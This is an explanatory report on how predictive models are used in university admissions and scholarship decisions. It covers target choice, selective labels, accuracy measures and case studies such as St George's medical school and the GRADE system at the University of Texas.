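# Predictive models in university admissions and scholarship allocation: accuracy, fairness and accountability

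## Where a predictive model enters the selection of students

In university admissions, a predictive model is a formula or computer program that uses patterns in earlier applicants' records to estimate something not yet known about an applicant, such as whether they will finish a degree. Universities use these models to sort applications, score essays, forecast who will enrol and decide how much scholarship money to offer. Some governments use them to check student grants. How much a model matters depends on what the institution does with its output, which in turn depends on its kind of admissions system.

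### Where the ranking decides

In a centralised system, applicants rank the courses they want, and an agency outside the universities makes each applicant at most one offer at a time under rules set beforehand. Neilson reviewed 149 countries in *The Rise of Coordinated Choice and Assignment Systems in Education Markets* and found such systems in higher education in 57 of them. Most of these systems rank applicants mainly on exam scores and grades.

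Ireland's selection process is about the simplest. The Central Applications Office (CAO) checks that applicants meet a course's minimum requirements, converts their exam results into points and ranks those who are eligible by points. It then makes offers from the top of the list until it has made as many as the university asked for. University College Dublin gives the example of an applicant ranked 20th for a course with 25 places, who gets an offer unless a course higher on their own list has already made one. A lottery can separate applicants with equal points. White (2026) reported in *CAO points 2026* that 35 honours-degree courses used random selection in 2026, ten more than the year before. Two of them, both in dentistry, required the maximum 625 points.

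That ranking converts existing exam results into points by a rule that people chose, without predicting anything. Chile's system looks more like a model because it combines test scores, school grades and rank within the school into one weighted score, but people chose those weights too. *Desirable Rankings* (2022) describes a separate formula for each degree programme. In a predictive model, software sets the weights by finding those that would best have predicted the outcome in past cases. The one forecast in the Irish procedure comes outside the ranking, when UCD decides how many offers to make based on the share of people it expects to accept.

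*Meritocracy and Its Discontents* (Moriguchi, Narita and Tanaka, 2024) traces the first known national ranking scheme of this sort to Japan in 1902, where it filled a small group of elite colleges open only to men. Under the 1917 version, the government ranked applicants by their scores on a single exam, breaking ties by lot, and selected as many as there were places across all the schools, regardless of which schools they had listed. It then went down this list by score, giving each applicant his first choice if that school still had room. Applicants who missed their first choice went through the same procedure for their second, then their third. An applicant whose listed schools were all full received no place.

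Japan switched several times between this and a decentralised system, in which an applicant could usually try for only one school, and the switches let the three economists compare cohorts. The centralised cohorts later produced about 15% more top-ranking bureaucrats. Centralisation also raised the number of entrants from the Tokyo region by about 10%, and they crowded out rural applicants. Machado and Szerman (2021) found in *Centralized college admissions and student composition* that Brazilian institutions joining a central clearinghouse ended up with a smaller share of women and older students on average. A change of admission rule can therefore shift who gets in without any predictive model, which makes it harder to tell whether a model caused a change in the intake.

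### Where people read the files

Holistic review is human assessment of a whole application, including essays, activities and background as well as grades. Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*, surveyed 345 four-year colleges for the College Board, which runs the SAT entrance test. Of those that answered the question, 88% used holistic review for at least some applicants. Many also used other methods, with 38% putting some applicants through a formula and 35% admitting some automatically for meeting criteria set by a state or university system. Among colleges that admit fewer than 40% of applicants, 14% used a formula and 3% admitted some applicants automatically.

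A ranking in a holistic system may only set the order in which staff read applications. Readers can overrule it in principle, but in practice that depends on how far down the list they get and how long they spend on the files there. If nobody opens the bottom third of the files, those applicants are rejected on rank alone, as they would be under the Irish points list. Something similar happens without software. Among colleges that review only some or most of their applicants holistically, 82% told Bloem and colleagues that grades or class rank influence which kind of review an applicant gets.

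Fierce competition for places is also less common in the United States than press coverage suggests. *College Admissions* (Klasik, 2025) reports that the three most competitive categories of college make up 21% of American colleges and only 11% of enrolments; most colleges accept most people who apply. At these colleges, a model that ranks applicants has little effect on who is admitted, and the model that sets the price probably matters more.

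### A pool of 10,000

In a hypothetical example, a university has 10,000 applicants for 1,000 places (its capacity). Its analysts collect the files of 40,000 past applicants, including what happened to them (the training data). They also choose the outcome the model should learn to predict (the target variable), such as past admission, first-year grades or completion of a degree. Software then finds the combination of grades, courses and other inputs that best reproduces that outcome in the old files, and applies it to the new applicants' files.

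The model gives each new applicant a score, often a probability between 0 and 1. Sorting the scores ranks the applicants from 1 to 10,000. With only 1,000 places, selection depends on an applicant's rank, not the score itself. A score of 0.30 might put someone 800th in a pool where the model gives few people high scores, and 6,000th in a pool where it gives most people high scores.

Dividing the ranked list into ten equal parts gives deciles of 1,000 people each. The top decile by model score is everyone ranked 1 to 1,000, which in this example happens to match the number of places. The top decile by a later outcome, such as first-year grades, would include some different people. The top pool is the highest-ranked group, which human reviewers consider first. The university can choose its size, which is 3,000 in this example.

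An applicant ranked 1,400th can get different results with the same score, depending on how the university uses the ranking. If it makes offers strictly by rank and stops at 1,000, she does not get one. If it expects 40% of those offered a place to accept, it must make 2,500 offers to fill 1,000 places, and she gets one. If it uses the ranking only to choose a top pool, her application is read early and the reader decides.

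### One application, from submission to aid offer

The table shows how that application moves through the process. Its last column gives the share of colleges that told Bloem and colleagues they used AI for each task in the 2024–25 admissions cycle.

| Stage | Work of the admissions office | Possible use of a model | Colleges reporting AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before submission | Contacting likely applicants | Choosing whom to contact | 18% |
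| Submission | Recording grades and courses | Reading transcripts | No separate figure |
| Triage | Dividing up the pile | Sorting the pool | 5% |
| Reading | Rating essays, letters and activities | Analysing written material; scoring it | 3%; 1% |
| Decision | Admitting, refusing or wait-listing | Ranking for admission | No figure |
| Enrolment forecast | Estimating how many will accept | Predicting whether each person will enrol | 13% (enrolment statistics of any kind) |
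| Aid offer | Setting an award | Recommending an amount | No figure |

Our applicant sends in a transcript, an essay and letters of recommendation. Much of the software used at this stage does clerical work. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) describes a tool at Georgia Tech that reads transfer students' transcripts so that staff don't have to type in each course. This involves no judgement of the student, but a misread grade would carry through to every later stage.

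After triage puts an applicant in the top pool, a reader opens her file. The reader may also see a machine-written summary, which Stony Brook University has tested for essays and letters, or a second essay score, as at Virginia Tech, where a language model checks the human reader's mark. According to Gecker, colleges stress that they do not rely on AI to make the decision that follows. That may well be true, but a model can still have a good deal of influence, since the person deciding has usually seen its output.

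After deciding whom to admit, a university still has to predict whether each student will enrol, which admissions offices call predicting yield, and decide what to charge them. EDUCAUSE's *Behind the Algorithm* (2026), a conference presentation on Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech, lists yield modelling and the packaging of financial aid among the areas where institutions already use AI. Vendors sell enrolment management software that does both, predicting whether applicants will enrol and recommending admission or aid offers. Applicants see the amount in their letter but not the modelling behind it.

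### Merit, need and discounts

That figure can come from very different kinds of award. A merit scholarship rewards achievement or promise. When the number of scholarships is fixed, awarding them resembles admission, because the provider ranks the candidates and makes awards in that order until the money runs out.

Need-based aid depends on what a student's family can afford. The best-known American example is the federal Pell Grant for low-income students. Income rules largely determine who qualifies, so a model has less to predict, but it can help find people who qualify and don't realize it. Gecker reports that Georgia Tech has tested a tool to do this.

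A discount, which colleges often also call a scholarship, is a price cut meant to persuade a particular student to enrol. Suppose the price is $40,000 and a model gives an applicant a 10% chance of enrolling. The college's expected revenue from her is $4,000. If a $10,000 discount would double her chance to 20%, the expected revenue would rise to $6,000. Another applicant, equally qualified and no richer, has a 90% chance of enrolling at full price. Even if the same discount made him certain to enrol, the college would collect $30,000 instead of an expected $36,000, so the software would recommend offering him no discount. He would be offered less because he was more likely to enrol, not because of merit or need, and neither student is likely to find out.

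### Why universities want these tools

The usual reason given for using predictive models in admissions is the number of applications. In the 2025–26 season, about 1.5 million people submitted 10,786,782 first-year applications to 1,146 colleges through the Common Application, a shared online form (Hughes, Correa and colleagues, 2026, *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*). *Deadline update, 2025–2026* (Herring, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure of 9.4 million because it counts only applications submitted by March 1 to 911 long-standing member colleges.

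Since 2016–17, the number of applicants on the platform has risen by 70%, and applications have risen by 154% because each person now applies to about seven colleges, 49% more than before. Some of this growth comes from universities that joined the platform, which had 701 members ten years ago, and brought applications they used to receive some other way. Among the 911 long-standing members, growth over the past year was 5%. Across the whole platform, it was slowest, at 3%, at colleges that admit fewer than a quarter of applicants. Some admissions offices still receive far more applications than they have places. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) cites a record 57,622 applications for about 7,000 places in a single year as a reason for changing how the university reviews essays. Applying to more colleges also makes yield harder to predict, since a student with several offers can accept only one,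 and this increases demand for enrolment forecasts as well as for faster reading.

Tight budgets also encourage adoption. Student Defense (2026), an American legal advocacy group, describes admissions offices with shrinking budgets and growing numbers of applications, and Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) likewise links adoption to funding pressure.

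Supporters hope most for consistency, because human readers tire and two of them can mark the same essay differently. "The AI does not get tired," Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Gecker. But consistency is only as useful as the judgement that the model repeats. Supporters also expect speed, which would let applicants get decisions earlier and learn sooner how many credits will transfer. And they hope to reach students whom a hurried office overlooks, such as those who have not claimed a Pell Grant they are eligible for, or those whose grades dipped during an illness that a summary might point out to a reader. These are mostly the expectations of people who built or bought the tools.

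Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, warn that if some racial groups have finished college less often in the past, a model trained on those records can predict failure for future students from those groups. This can happen even if the model does not use race, because neighbourhood, school district and family income carry much of the same information. Student Defense wants colleges to disclose how they use AI before anyone applies, though secrecy in admissions is not new. Many top-ranked colleges do not publish even their minimum academic requirements, according to McLean (2026) in *Should elite colleges share academic cutoffs for admissions?*. In a later report, summarised by Sanchez (2026) in *Student Protections Haven’t Kept Up With Higher Ed’s Adoption of AI*, Student Defense points out that software can appear to work flawlessly while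 making mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. A model's mistake can also affect more applicants than a careless reader's, because the model can repeat it across the entire pool.

### How many institutions use them

No reliable count exists of the institutions that use predictive models in admissions. The College Board survey went to about 2,800 institutions; 345 replied, and fewer than 280 of those answered the questions on AI. The survey covered 2024–25, the year before Virginia Tech introduced its essay scorer. Because the questions used the term "Artificial Intelligence", an office that has forecast enrolment with an ordinary statistical formula for years could reasonably have answered yes or no.

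Other surveys give very different numbers. *8 in 10 colleges will use AI in admissions by 2024*, a 2023 survey by the commercial website Intelligent.com, found that 28% of respondents at small institutions and 37% at medium-sized ones said their institution already used AI in admissions. Among respondents at institutions of any size that used it, 73% said that it reviewed letters of recommendation. If that share held at small institutions, about a fifth of them had software reviewing letters in 2023, while Bloem and colleagues found that 3% of colleges were using AI to analyse written material of any kind a year or more later. The College Board's figures are better documented, but they are a rough guide at best because the response rate was low. Ruby Bhattacharya, who chairs the admission practices committee of the National Association for College Admission Counseling, told Gecker that the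 prevalence of AI was difficult to gauge because the trend was so new. In September 2026 the chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce was still asking the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, how widespread these uses are.

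## Deciding what the model should predict

The analysts with 40,000 old files have to pick a target variable before they can train a model. The main options are the admissions committee's past decisions and the later results of the students who enrolled.

Past decisions are convenient to predict because every file contains one, whereas completion takes years to observe, and the university never learns it for applicants it rejected. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) describes ranking applicants by their predicted chance of admission as a common but potentially fraught use of machine learning in admissions. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims evaluated such a model as a replacement for the test scores that American colleges have used to divide large applicant pools into groups for review.

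### What each target counts as merit

A model trained on past decisions estimates how likely the committee would have been to admit a given applicant, so a model that matched those decisions perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them. Merit then means whatever the committee rewarded, whether or not its members would have acknowledged it. If they favoured the children of alumni, a model that includes this preference will match their decisions better than one that doesn't, and so will look more accurate.

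Students' later results at least reflect what they did, but choosing one as the target also defines merit, so the choice should be deliberate. A model that predicts first-year grades favours applicants who resemble students who took leniently marked courses or had already covered the material at school. If the target is completion, a student who drops out in the third year for lack of money counts the same as one who failed every exam, and a student who barely passes counts the same as the best in the year. Ranking by completion therefore tends to favour safe applicants over brilliant but erratic ones, which some universities may want.

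The choice of target can also change how a model rates the same applicant. Suppose a committee has for years demanded better grades from applicants at rural schools than from everyone else. A model trained to predict the committee's decisions will mark rural applicants down, while one trained to predict degree results may mark them up, because the few who got in were unusually good. The second model's estimate could be badly wrong for the average rural applicant, even though that model sounds fairer.

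### The outcomes nobody has seen

The reason is that the university knows later outcomes only for the applicants it admitted, a problem known as selective labels. An invented example shows how much this can matter.

Suppose 2,000 people apply, half with high grades and half with middling ones. The committee admits all 1,000 applicants with high grades, and 800 of them complete their degrees. It admits only 100 of the others, choosing those whose teachers wrote exceptional letters, and 90 of them complete their degrees. If it had admitted the remaining 900 as well, 450 of them would have completed theirs.

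| Grades | Applied | Admitted | Completed | Completion rate among those admitted | Rate if the university had admitted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% |
| Middling | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 54% |

The university needs the last column but can't fill in its bottom figure. If the database holds grades but no letters, a model trained on it will rank applicants with middling grades above those with high grades. Testing the model on newly admitted students won't reveal the mistake, because the committee chose them in the same way, and ten times as much data would give the same 80% and 90%.

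Adding the letters would help here. But committees also respond to things that are never recorded, such as how someone came across in an interview. The files also contain no outcomes for any kind of applicant the committee always refused, so the model's scores for them are extrapolated from other people. The direct remedy would be to use a lottery to admit some applicants whom the committee would normally refuse and see how they do, but a selective university might find this hard to justify to the applicants it still turned down.

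A model that predicts past decisions avoids this problem because every applicant received a decision. But building such a model doesn't test whether those decisions were any good, a weakness that caused problems at a London medical school in the 1980s.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's and one of its selectors, began writing a program in the 1970s to do the first sift of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school had about 2,500 applicants a year, and its selectors rejected three-quarters of them on the written application alone. About 70% of those who reached an interview got an offer, so most rejections came at the first sift. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between selectors.

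He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote a program to mimic their choices and kept adjusting it. In 1979 the school had both the program and the human selectors assess applicants. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum describes the result as agreement 90 to 95% of the time, which is a different measure, because two sets of scores can correlate closely and still put many applicants on opposite sides of a cut-off. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

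The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It used this, together with sex and other details, to calculate the score that decided who got an interview, where a lower score was better. IEEE Spectrum reports that the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated breaches of Britain's race relations law, later found that a non-European name alone could add 15 points to an applicant's score and that being a woman added three on average.

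*A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) is a first-hand account of the discovery. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, had written to the dean several times about a handwritten number he kept seeing on application forms. In November 1986 he happened to pass an office where an administrator, William Evans, was running the program. Collier asked him to enter the applicant as a white man, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to a non-white woman, the score rose to 37. The first score would have led to an interview and the second to a rejection. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the Commission's figures, 15 and three.

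Evans had raised the problem in 1984, and Collier quotes an internal memo in which his manager told him to keep it confidential. Other staff had noticed the rules on names and birthplaces during an internal review, but Franglen assured them that these came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. When Collier confronted him in 1986, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse."

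Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission, which found it guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is up to 240 people over the four years that Collier says the program was in use. The Commission decided not to serve a formal non-discrimination notice. The school tried to contact those affected and offered places to three people it had rejected.

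The Commission's recommendations mostly concerned the staff. It said that anyone taking part in selection should find out what a program contains, and that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted the national form to ask about ethnic origin, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a school was admitting a fair share of applicants from each group.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools, with 12% of its students having non-European names, against 5% at Westminster. But the absence of new bias makes the 1979 test look worse, because the close match that persuaded administrators to trust the program partly measured how well Franglen had copied the existing discrimination. A program that treated women and men alike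 would have scored lower on that test. Collier's test, which took two entries on a keyboard, exposed the problem.

### GRADE at the University of Texas

GRADE, short for Graduate Admissions Evaluator, had the same kind of target, since it predicted whether the committee would admit an applicant. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) built it for the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin, where PhD applications had almost tripled since the early 1990s. The old practice of giving every file at least two full reviews would have taken an estimated 700 hours of faculty time. They trained the model on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012.

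GRADE used logistic regression. It turned each file into 427 numbers, multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results. If the total is s, the predicted probability of admission is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a total of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Training found the weights that best fit the past decisions, subject to a penalty on large weights that pushed many of them to exactly zero. Only 58 of the 427 numbers ended up with a nonzero weight.

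Those numbers covered grades, scores on the GRE (a standard test for graduate applicants), research area, preferred supervisor and previous universities. To represent a university's reputation, the designers surveyed the faculty and sorted institutions into "elite", "good" and "other". They also calculated how often the committee had admitted earlier applicants from the same university, and that rate became one of the most heavily weighted inputs. An applicant could therefore be rated lower because the committee had turned down other people from her university.

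Software reduced the words in recommendation letters to 50 numbers. Terms such as "best", "award" and "research" predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection. The applicant's statement of purpose did not improve the predictions, so the designers left it out. They had no reliable way to extract publications, awards or the standing of the letter writers, so they told reviewers to look for these themselves.

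In 2013 the committee admitted 92 of 588 applicants, and GRADE predicted 87.1% of the decisions correctly. Its designers point out that predicting rejection for everybody would have been right 84.4% of the time, or for about 16 fewer applicants. (The paper gives the number of rejections as 546, but 588 minus 92 is 496, which fits its percentages.) GRADE did much better at the extremes, where it could identify about a tenth of the successful applicants without error, and about half of the unsuccessful ones while wrongly including almost nobody the committee admitted.

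The model was useful for deciding which files to read closely. The designers converted each probability into a score on the reviewers' 0-to-5 scale and added a comment listing the applicant's two strongest and two weakest points. The 148 applicants who scored between 3.83 and 4.4 got a full review. For the 27 above that range and the 413 at or below 3.83, a reviewer checked the score and did a full review only if they disagreed with it. Checking a score took about a fifth as long as a full review. After a second round on 103 applications, most of them borderline, the whole committee met to make the final decisions.

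The department needed 362 full reviews for 588 applicants in 2013, compared with 1,125 for 545 applicants in 2011. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that reviewing took 145 hours instead of 549, a saving of 74%. This estimate excludes 150 further reviews by committee members who ignored the instructions. At an average of 20 minutes each, these would add 50 hours and reduce the saving to about 64%.

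A more serious weakness is that the 87.1% accuracy figure comes from 2013, when GRADE partly shaped the decisions it was tested against. Reviewers that year could see GRADE's score, and if they agreed with it after a quick check, it became the applicant's score. The designers had hidden the scores from reviewers during a 2012 trial, which would have made for a cleaner test. Retraining on later years would have made the problem worse, because GRADE would have influenced more and more of the past decisions used to train it.

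Few people outside the department had heard of GRADE until late 2020, when its designers gave a talk to physicists at the University of Maryland. The news site Inside Higher Ed reported the reaction. Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, said that letters and personal statements give a chance to people whose grades understate their ability, and that GRADE removed that chance. Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, thought that telling a reader the algorithm had marked an applicant for rejection would inevitably bias that reader. Manish Raghavan, who researches algorithmic bias at Cornell, was surprised that nobody seemed to have audited how scores differed between demographic groups.

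The designers answered that GRADE only replicated what the committee was already doing, and the university said that at least one faculty member had looked at every application. The designers had also tried gender, ethnicity and national origin as inputs, and took the zero weight on all three as evidence that the committee judged on academic merit. This inference is weak because the penalty tends to remove an input when others carry much the same information. If a committee undervalued women's colleges or historically Black universities, the weights on institutions could reflect this while those on gender and ethnicity stayed at zero. The result is compatible with either a fair or an unfair committee, and it is hard to say which Texas had without the audit Raghavan had in mind.

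Accounts differ on when and why the department stopped using GRADE. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the department tweeted on 1 December 2020, the day of the Maryland talk, that it had phased the system out because of the potential to encode bias. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that changes in data and software had made it too hard to maintain. Lee and colleagues credit the critics with getting it discontinued, but Texas Standard reports that the department stopped using it in early 2020, months before the public criticism. By then the department had used it for seven years and was receiving more than 1,200 applications a year.

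### Last year's competition

One of GRADE's weights lowered the chances of applicants in machine learning and robotics. Waters and Miikkulainen explain that the department received many well-qualified applicants in those areas. The weight therefore reflected how crowded those areas were between 2009 and 2012. If applicants had shifted to another area, the weight would have been wrong, even with the same committee applying the same standards.

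*Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI-26, shows that this is a general problem. An ordinary model scores each applicant separately and predicts admission if the score passes a fixed threshold. A university with q places chooses from the whole pool at once. When a pool X has more than q applicants, the set of people the university accepts, C(X), always contains exactly q people. If a newcomer gets in, somebody else has to drop out, whereas the fixed threshold would admit one more person.

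Two properties describe how an admissions process responds to a new applicant. Its instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change when one person joins the pool. Its variability, defined for processes with an instability of 1, is the number of different people who might lose their place, depending on who the newcomer is. A school that takes the top q applicants by grades scores 1 on both, because only the lowest-ranked admitted applicant is at risk. If it fills half its places by English scores and half by maths scores, instability is still 1 but variability is 2, since a newcomer strong in maths would displace a different person from one strong in English.

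Instability can be much higher when a school wants a balanced group. In the paper's example, a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists, runs short of cellists and fills the spare places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department accepts her and a violinist it would otherwise have rejected. Two bassists lose their places, so one new applicant changes the results of three others.

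Ranking applicants and predicting admission for the top q, instead of using a fixed threshold, solves the problem when both measures equal 1. Dong and colleagues prove that no model of this type can exactly reproduce a process in which either measure is higher than 1. Many holistic committees probably use such a process, because they look for a mix of subjects, backgrounds and talents.

To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers used the applicant pools of 199 New York City high-school programmes in 2021 and 2022. Because these programmes publish their rules, a simulator could apply the same rules to any pool, so policy changes could not explain changes in accuracy. The researchers trained models on the 2021 results, then replaced the 2021 applicants with 2022 applicants a tenth at a time. Under invented rules with no limit on places, accuracy stayed roughly level. With limits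 it fell, and it fell faster under more unstable rules. It fell even for the 2021 applicants whose records had been used to train the model, because the 2022 applicants had changed who got in. Accuracy barely fell for programmes with a single ranking, but fell more for those that combined several.

The experiment covered high schools with explicit rules and deliberately removed every other source of difficulty, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be at a university with a human committee. It is still a reason not to use past admission as the target. Whether a student finishes a degree hardly depends on who else applied that year, so a model that predicts completion mostly avoids this problem, though it still has to be built from the records of admitted students.

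### Whether to decide by prediction at all

Some critics think the basic idea would still be flawed even with better targets and data. Dong and colleagues cite *Against predictive optimization* (2024), in which Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue against basing decisions about people on algorithms built to maximise predictive accuracy, partly because populations change, which limits how well any such model can do. Rolston objected more simply that a person can check whether software has sorted photographs of dogs correctly, but "there's no obvious correct answer" about who deserves a doctoral place.

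Selective labels make this objection stronger. If a university refuses an applicant because a model predicts she will drop out, she can never prove the model wrong. Even a correct prediction doesn't settle whether to refuse an applicant or help her, because someone with a 50% chance of finishing might have an 80% chance with a grant or extra teaching. In research on Wisconsin schools that Dong and colleagues cite, Perdomo and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting graduation student by student did no better than predicting and intervening at the level of whole schools.

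The usual reply is that people make predictions too. A committee that rejects someone as unlikely to cope has made a forecast without writing down what it was predicting, and it also never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Human readers also disagree with each other. At Texas, two reviewers' scores were within 0.2 points of each other on only about half the files. Reviewers can also be biased in ways that are hard to identify. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork at Oxford by Zimdars, who found evidence that selectors' unconscious bias favoured white, male and professional-class applicants. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, four years after Collier's discovery. Ethnic minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to get in, and surname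 predicted acceptance better than ethnicity did.

Software is also easier to test. At St George's, changing two entries was enough to show what the program did, and the code gave the Commission concrete evidence that is hard to get from a panel of doctors. But this helps only if someone examines the program. Many of the staff there did not know what it contained, and those who knew failed to report it outside the school.

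The reply shows that scrapping a model won't by itself make selection fair. But it is a poor defence of models trained on past decisions, because if human judgement is that unreliable, models shouldn't copy it. The better argument for those models is that they save time and treat similar applications the same way. A model that predicts students' later results could in principle do more by finding good students whom committees overlook, but a university can't know whether it does until it has admitted some of them. Until then, using a low score to give an application a closer reading is easier to justify than using it to reject the applicant, because if the model is wrong, the closer reading wastes only 20 minutes of a reader's time.

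## Measuring accuracy when only a tenth of applicants can be chosen

Once the analysts have chosen a target variable, they need to measure how well the model predicts it. As with GRADE, the percentage of correct predictions is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. If one applicant in ten would become a top performer, a model that predicts "no" for everybody is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the top performers.

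### Precision, recall, AUC and calibration

Precision is the share of selected applicants who have the outcome the university wants. Recall is the share of all applicants with that outcome whom the university selects. If it makes 1,000 offers and 300 go to future top performers, precision is 30%. If the pool contained 1,500 future top performers, recall is 20%. A university can always raise recall by selecting more applicants, so a recall figure means little without the size of the selected group.

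The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Analysts draw the curve, called a ROC curve, by moving a cut-off down the ranked list and plotting the share of positive cases above it against the share of negative cases above it. Because the AUC covers the whole ranking, researchers can report it without deciding how many people to select. But covering the whole ranking is a drawback for a university with a fixed number of places, since the order of most of the list doesn't affect its offers. For example, moving a weak applicant from 6,000th to 9,000th improves the AUC without changing who gets an offer.

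Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates later observed. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 applicants a 30% probability each, about 60 of them should have the outcome. A well-calibrated model can still rank applicants badly. If a tenth of applicants succeed, a model that gives everyone 10% is perfectly calibrated but ranks no one above anyone else. Halving all of a model's probabilities ruins its calibration without changing anyone's rank. Calibration therefore matters less for filling places from the top of a list than for forecasting how many students will enrol.

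### A thousand places and a thousand top performers

The hypothetical university described earlier has 10,000 applicants and 1,000 places. Its top performers are the 1,000 applicants who would be in the top decile by first-year grades if everyone enrolled. The following illustration, which is not a study's result, shows how many of them a model with a given AUC would select.

Assume that the model's scores follow a normal distribution among the top performers and another among the remaining 9,000 applicants, with equal variance but a higher average for the top performers. Let d be the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Then

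AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a gap of 0.74, and an AUC of 0.87 to a gap of 1.59.

If t is the cut-off, measured from the average score of the 9,000, the university fills its places exactly when

1,000 × [1 − Φ(t − d)] + 9,000 × [1 − Φ(t)] = 1,000.

With an AUC of 0.70, the cut-off is 1.39 and about 26% of the top performers score above it. The university admits about 260 top performers and 740 other applicants, and rejects the remaining 740 top performers. With an AUC of 0.87, the cut-off is 1.59, which is also the top performers' average score, so half of them get in. Precision equals recall in both cases because there are as many places as top performers. A lottery would admit 10% of the top performers.

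In this example, 1,000 of 10,000 applicants can be chosen, and half the offers go to the wrong people even though the model has an AUC of 0.87. Only 5.6% of the 9,000 applicants who should be turned down score above the cut-off, but that is about 500 people. For 90% of offers to go to the right people (a precision of 90%), the model would need an AUC above 0.99.

Selecting a larger group makes any model look better. The table gives the share of the 1,000 top performers that each method would include.

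| Applicants selected | Lottery | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 30% | 55% | 81% |
| 5,700 | 57% | 80% | 95% |

Real scores need not follow normal curves, and two models with the same AUC can differ greatly in how accurately they pick the top applicants. In a pool of 10,000 applicants with 1,000 top performers, one model might rank 400 of the top performers first and order everyone else at random. Another might rank 3,600 of the weaker applicants last and order everyone else at random. Both have an AUC of exactly 0.70, but with 1,000 places to fill, the first has a precision of about 44% and the second about 16%.

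Figures from a real admissions office show a similar gap between measures. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict admission at a highly selective American university. On regular applicants from 2020–21 whose files were not used in training, the models had AUCs of 0.869 and 0.878 but average precision of only 0.325 and 0.345. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at each admitted applicant in the ranked list. Guessing would score roughly the admission rate, which was 5.4% for regular applicants the following year, so the models did far better than chance. But on average, only about a third of the applicants from the top of the list down to an admitted applicant were people the university admitted.

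For applicants in the early-decision round of 2021–22, who promise to enrol if admitted, the AUCs fell to 0.809 and 0.820 while average precision rose to 0.521 and 0.549. Precision probably rose because colleges usually admit a larger share of early applicants, and a higher base rate raises precision even if the ranking gets worse. Comparing precision between two colleges therefore makes little sense without knowing what share of applicants each admits.

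Counting top performers also has a drawback, because it treats admitting a student who would have come 1,001st as the same mistake as admitting one who fails every exam. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) looked at average performance instead, using more than 13,000 applications from roughly a decade. They found that GRE scores substantially improved predictions, but estimated that using the scores would lead an American master's programme in public policy to admit students who performed only 0.03 grade points better. They explain that better predictions often lead to the same decisions, and that where the decisions differ, the programme is often choosing between similarly qualified people. Before paying for a more accurate model, a university should therefore check which offers would change and how much better the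 new students would be.

### A top pool containing 57% of applicants

Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, complained that most earlier work reported overall performance without discussing what it meant for admissions practice. One study they criticised reported an accuracy of 0.783 and an AUC of 0.871 without a baseline. Lee and colleagues compared their own model with the method it might replace.

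The researchers studied a selective American university that had been using test scores to sort applications into top, middle and bottom pools. Staff began with the top pool but read every file. The researchers took 13,248 applications from 2019–20 and removed the main test scores, to imitate a year when submitting them was optional. They had no recommendation letters, transcripts or answers to the university's own essay questions. Their model used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together many small sets of yes-or-no rules, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. They trained it on 80% of the files and tested it on the other 2,650.

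The university had admitted 309 of those 2,650 applicants. Its test-score method had placed 1,509 applicants (57%) in the top pool, including 255 (82.5%) of the 309 admitted. The model's 1,509 highest-ranked applicants included 284 (91.9%) of the 309. The model also put fewer of the admitted applicants in the bottom pool, 4.5% compared with 9.7% for the test-score method.

This improvement is useful to a university that wants to avoid overlooking good files, but a pool containing 57% of applicants doesn't test how well a model selects the top tenth. A random pool of that size would have caught about 57% of the admitted applicants, and in the illustration above even the model with an AUC of 0.70 catches 80% of its targets in a pool this wide. Precision was also similar for the two methods, at 19% for the model's pool and 17% for the test-score pool. Even a perfect model could have reached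 only about 20%, because the pool had 1,509 places and only 309 applicants were admitted.

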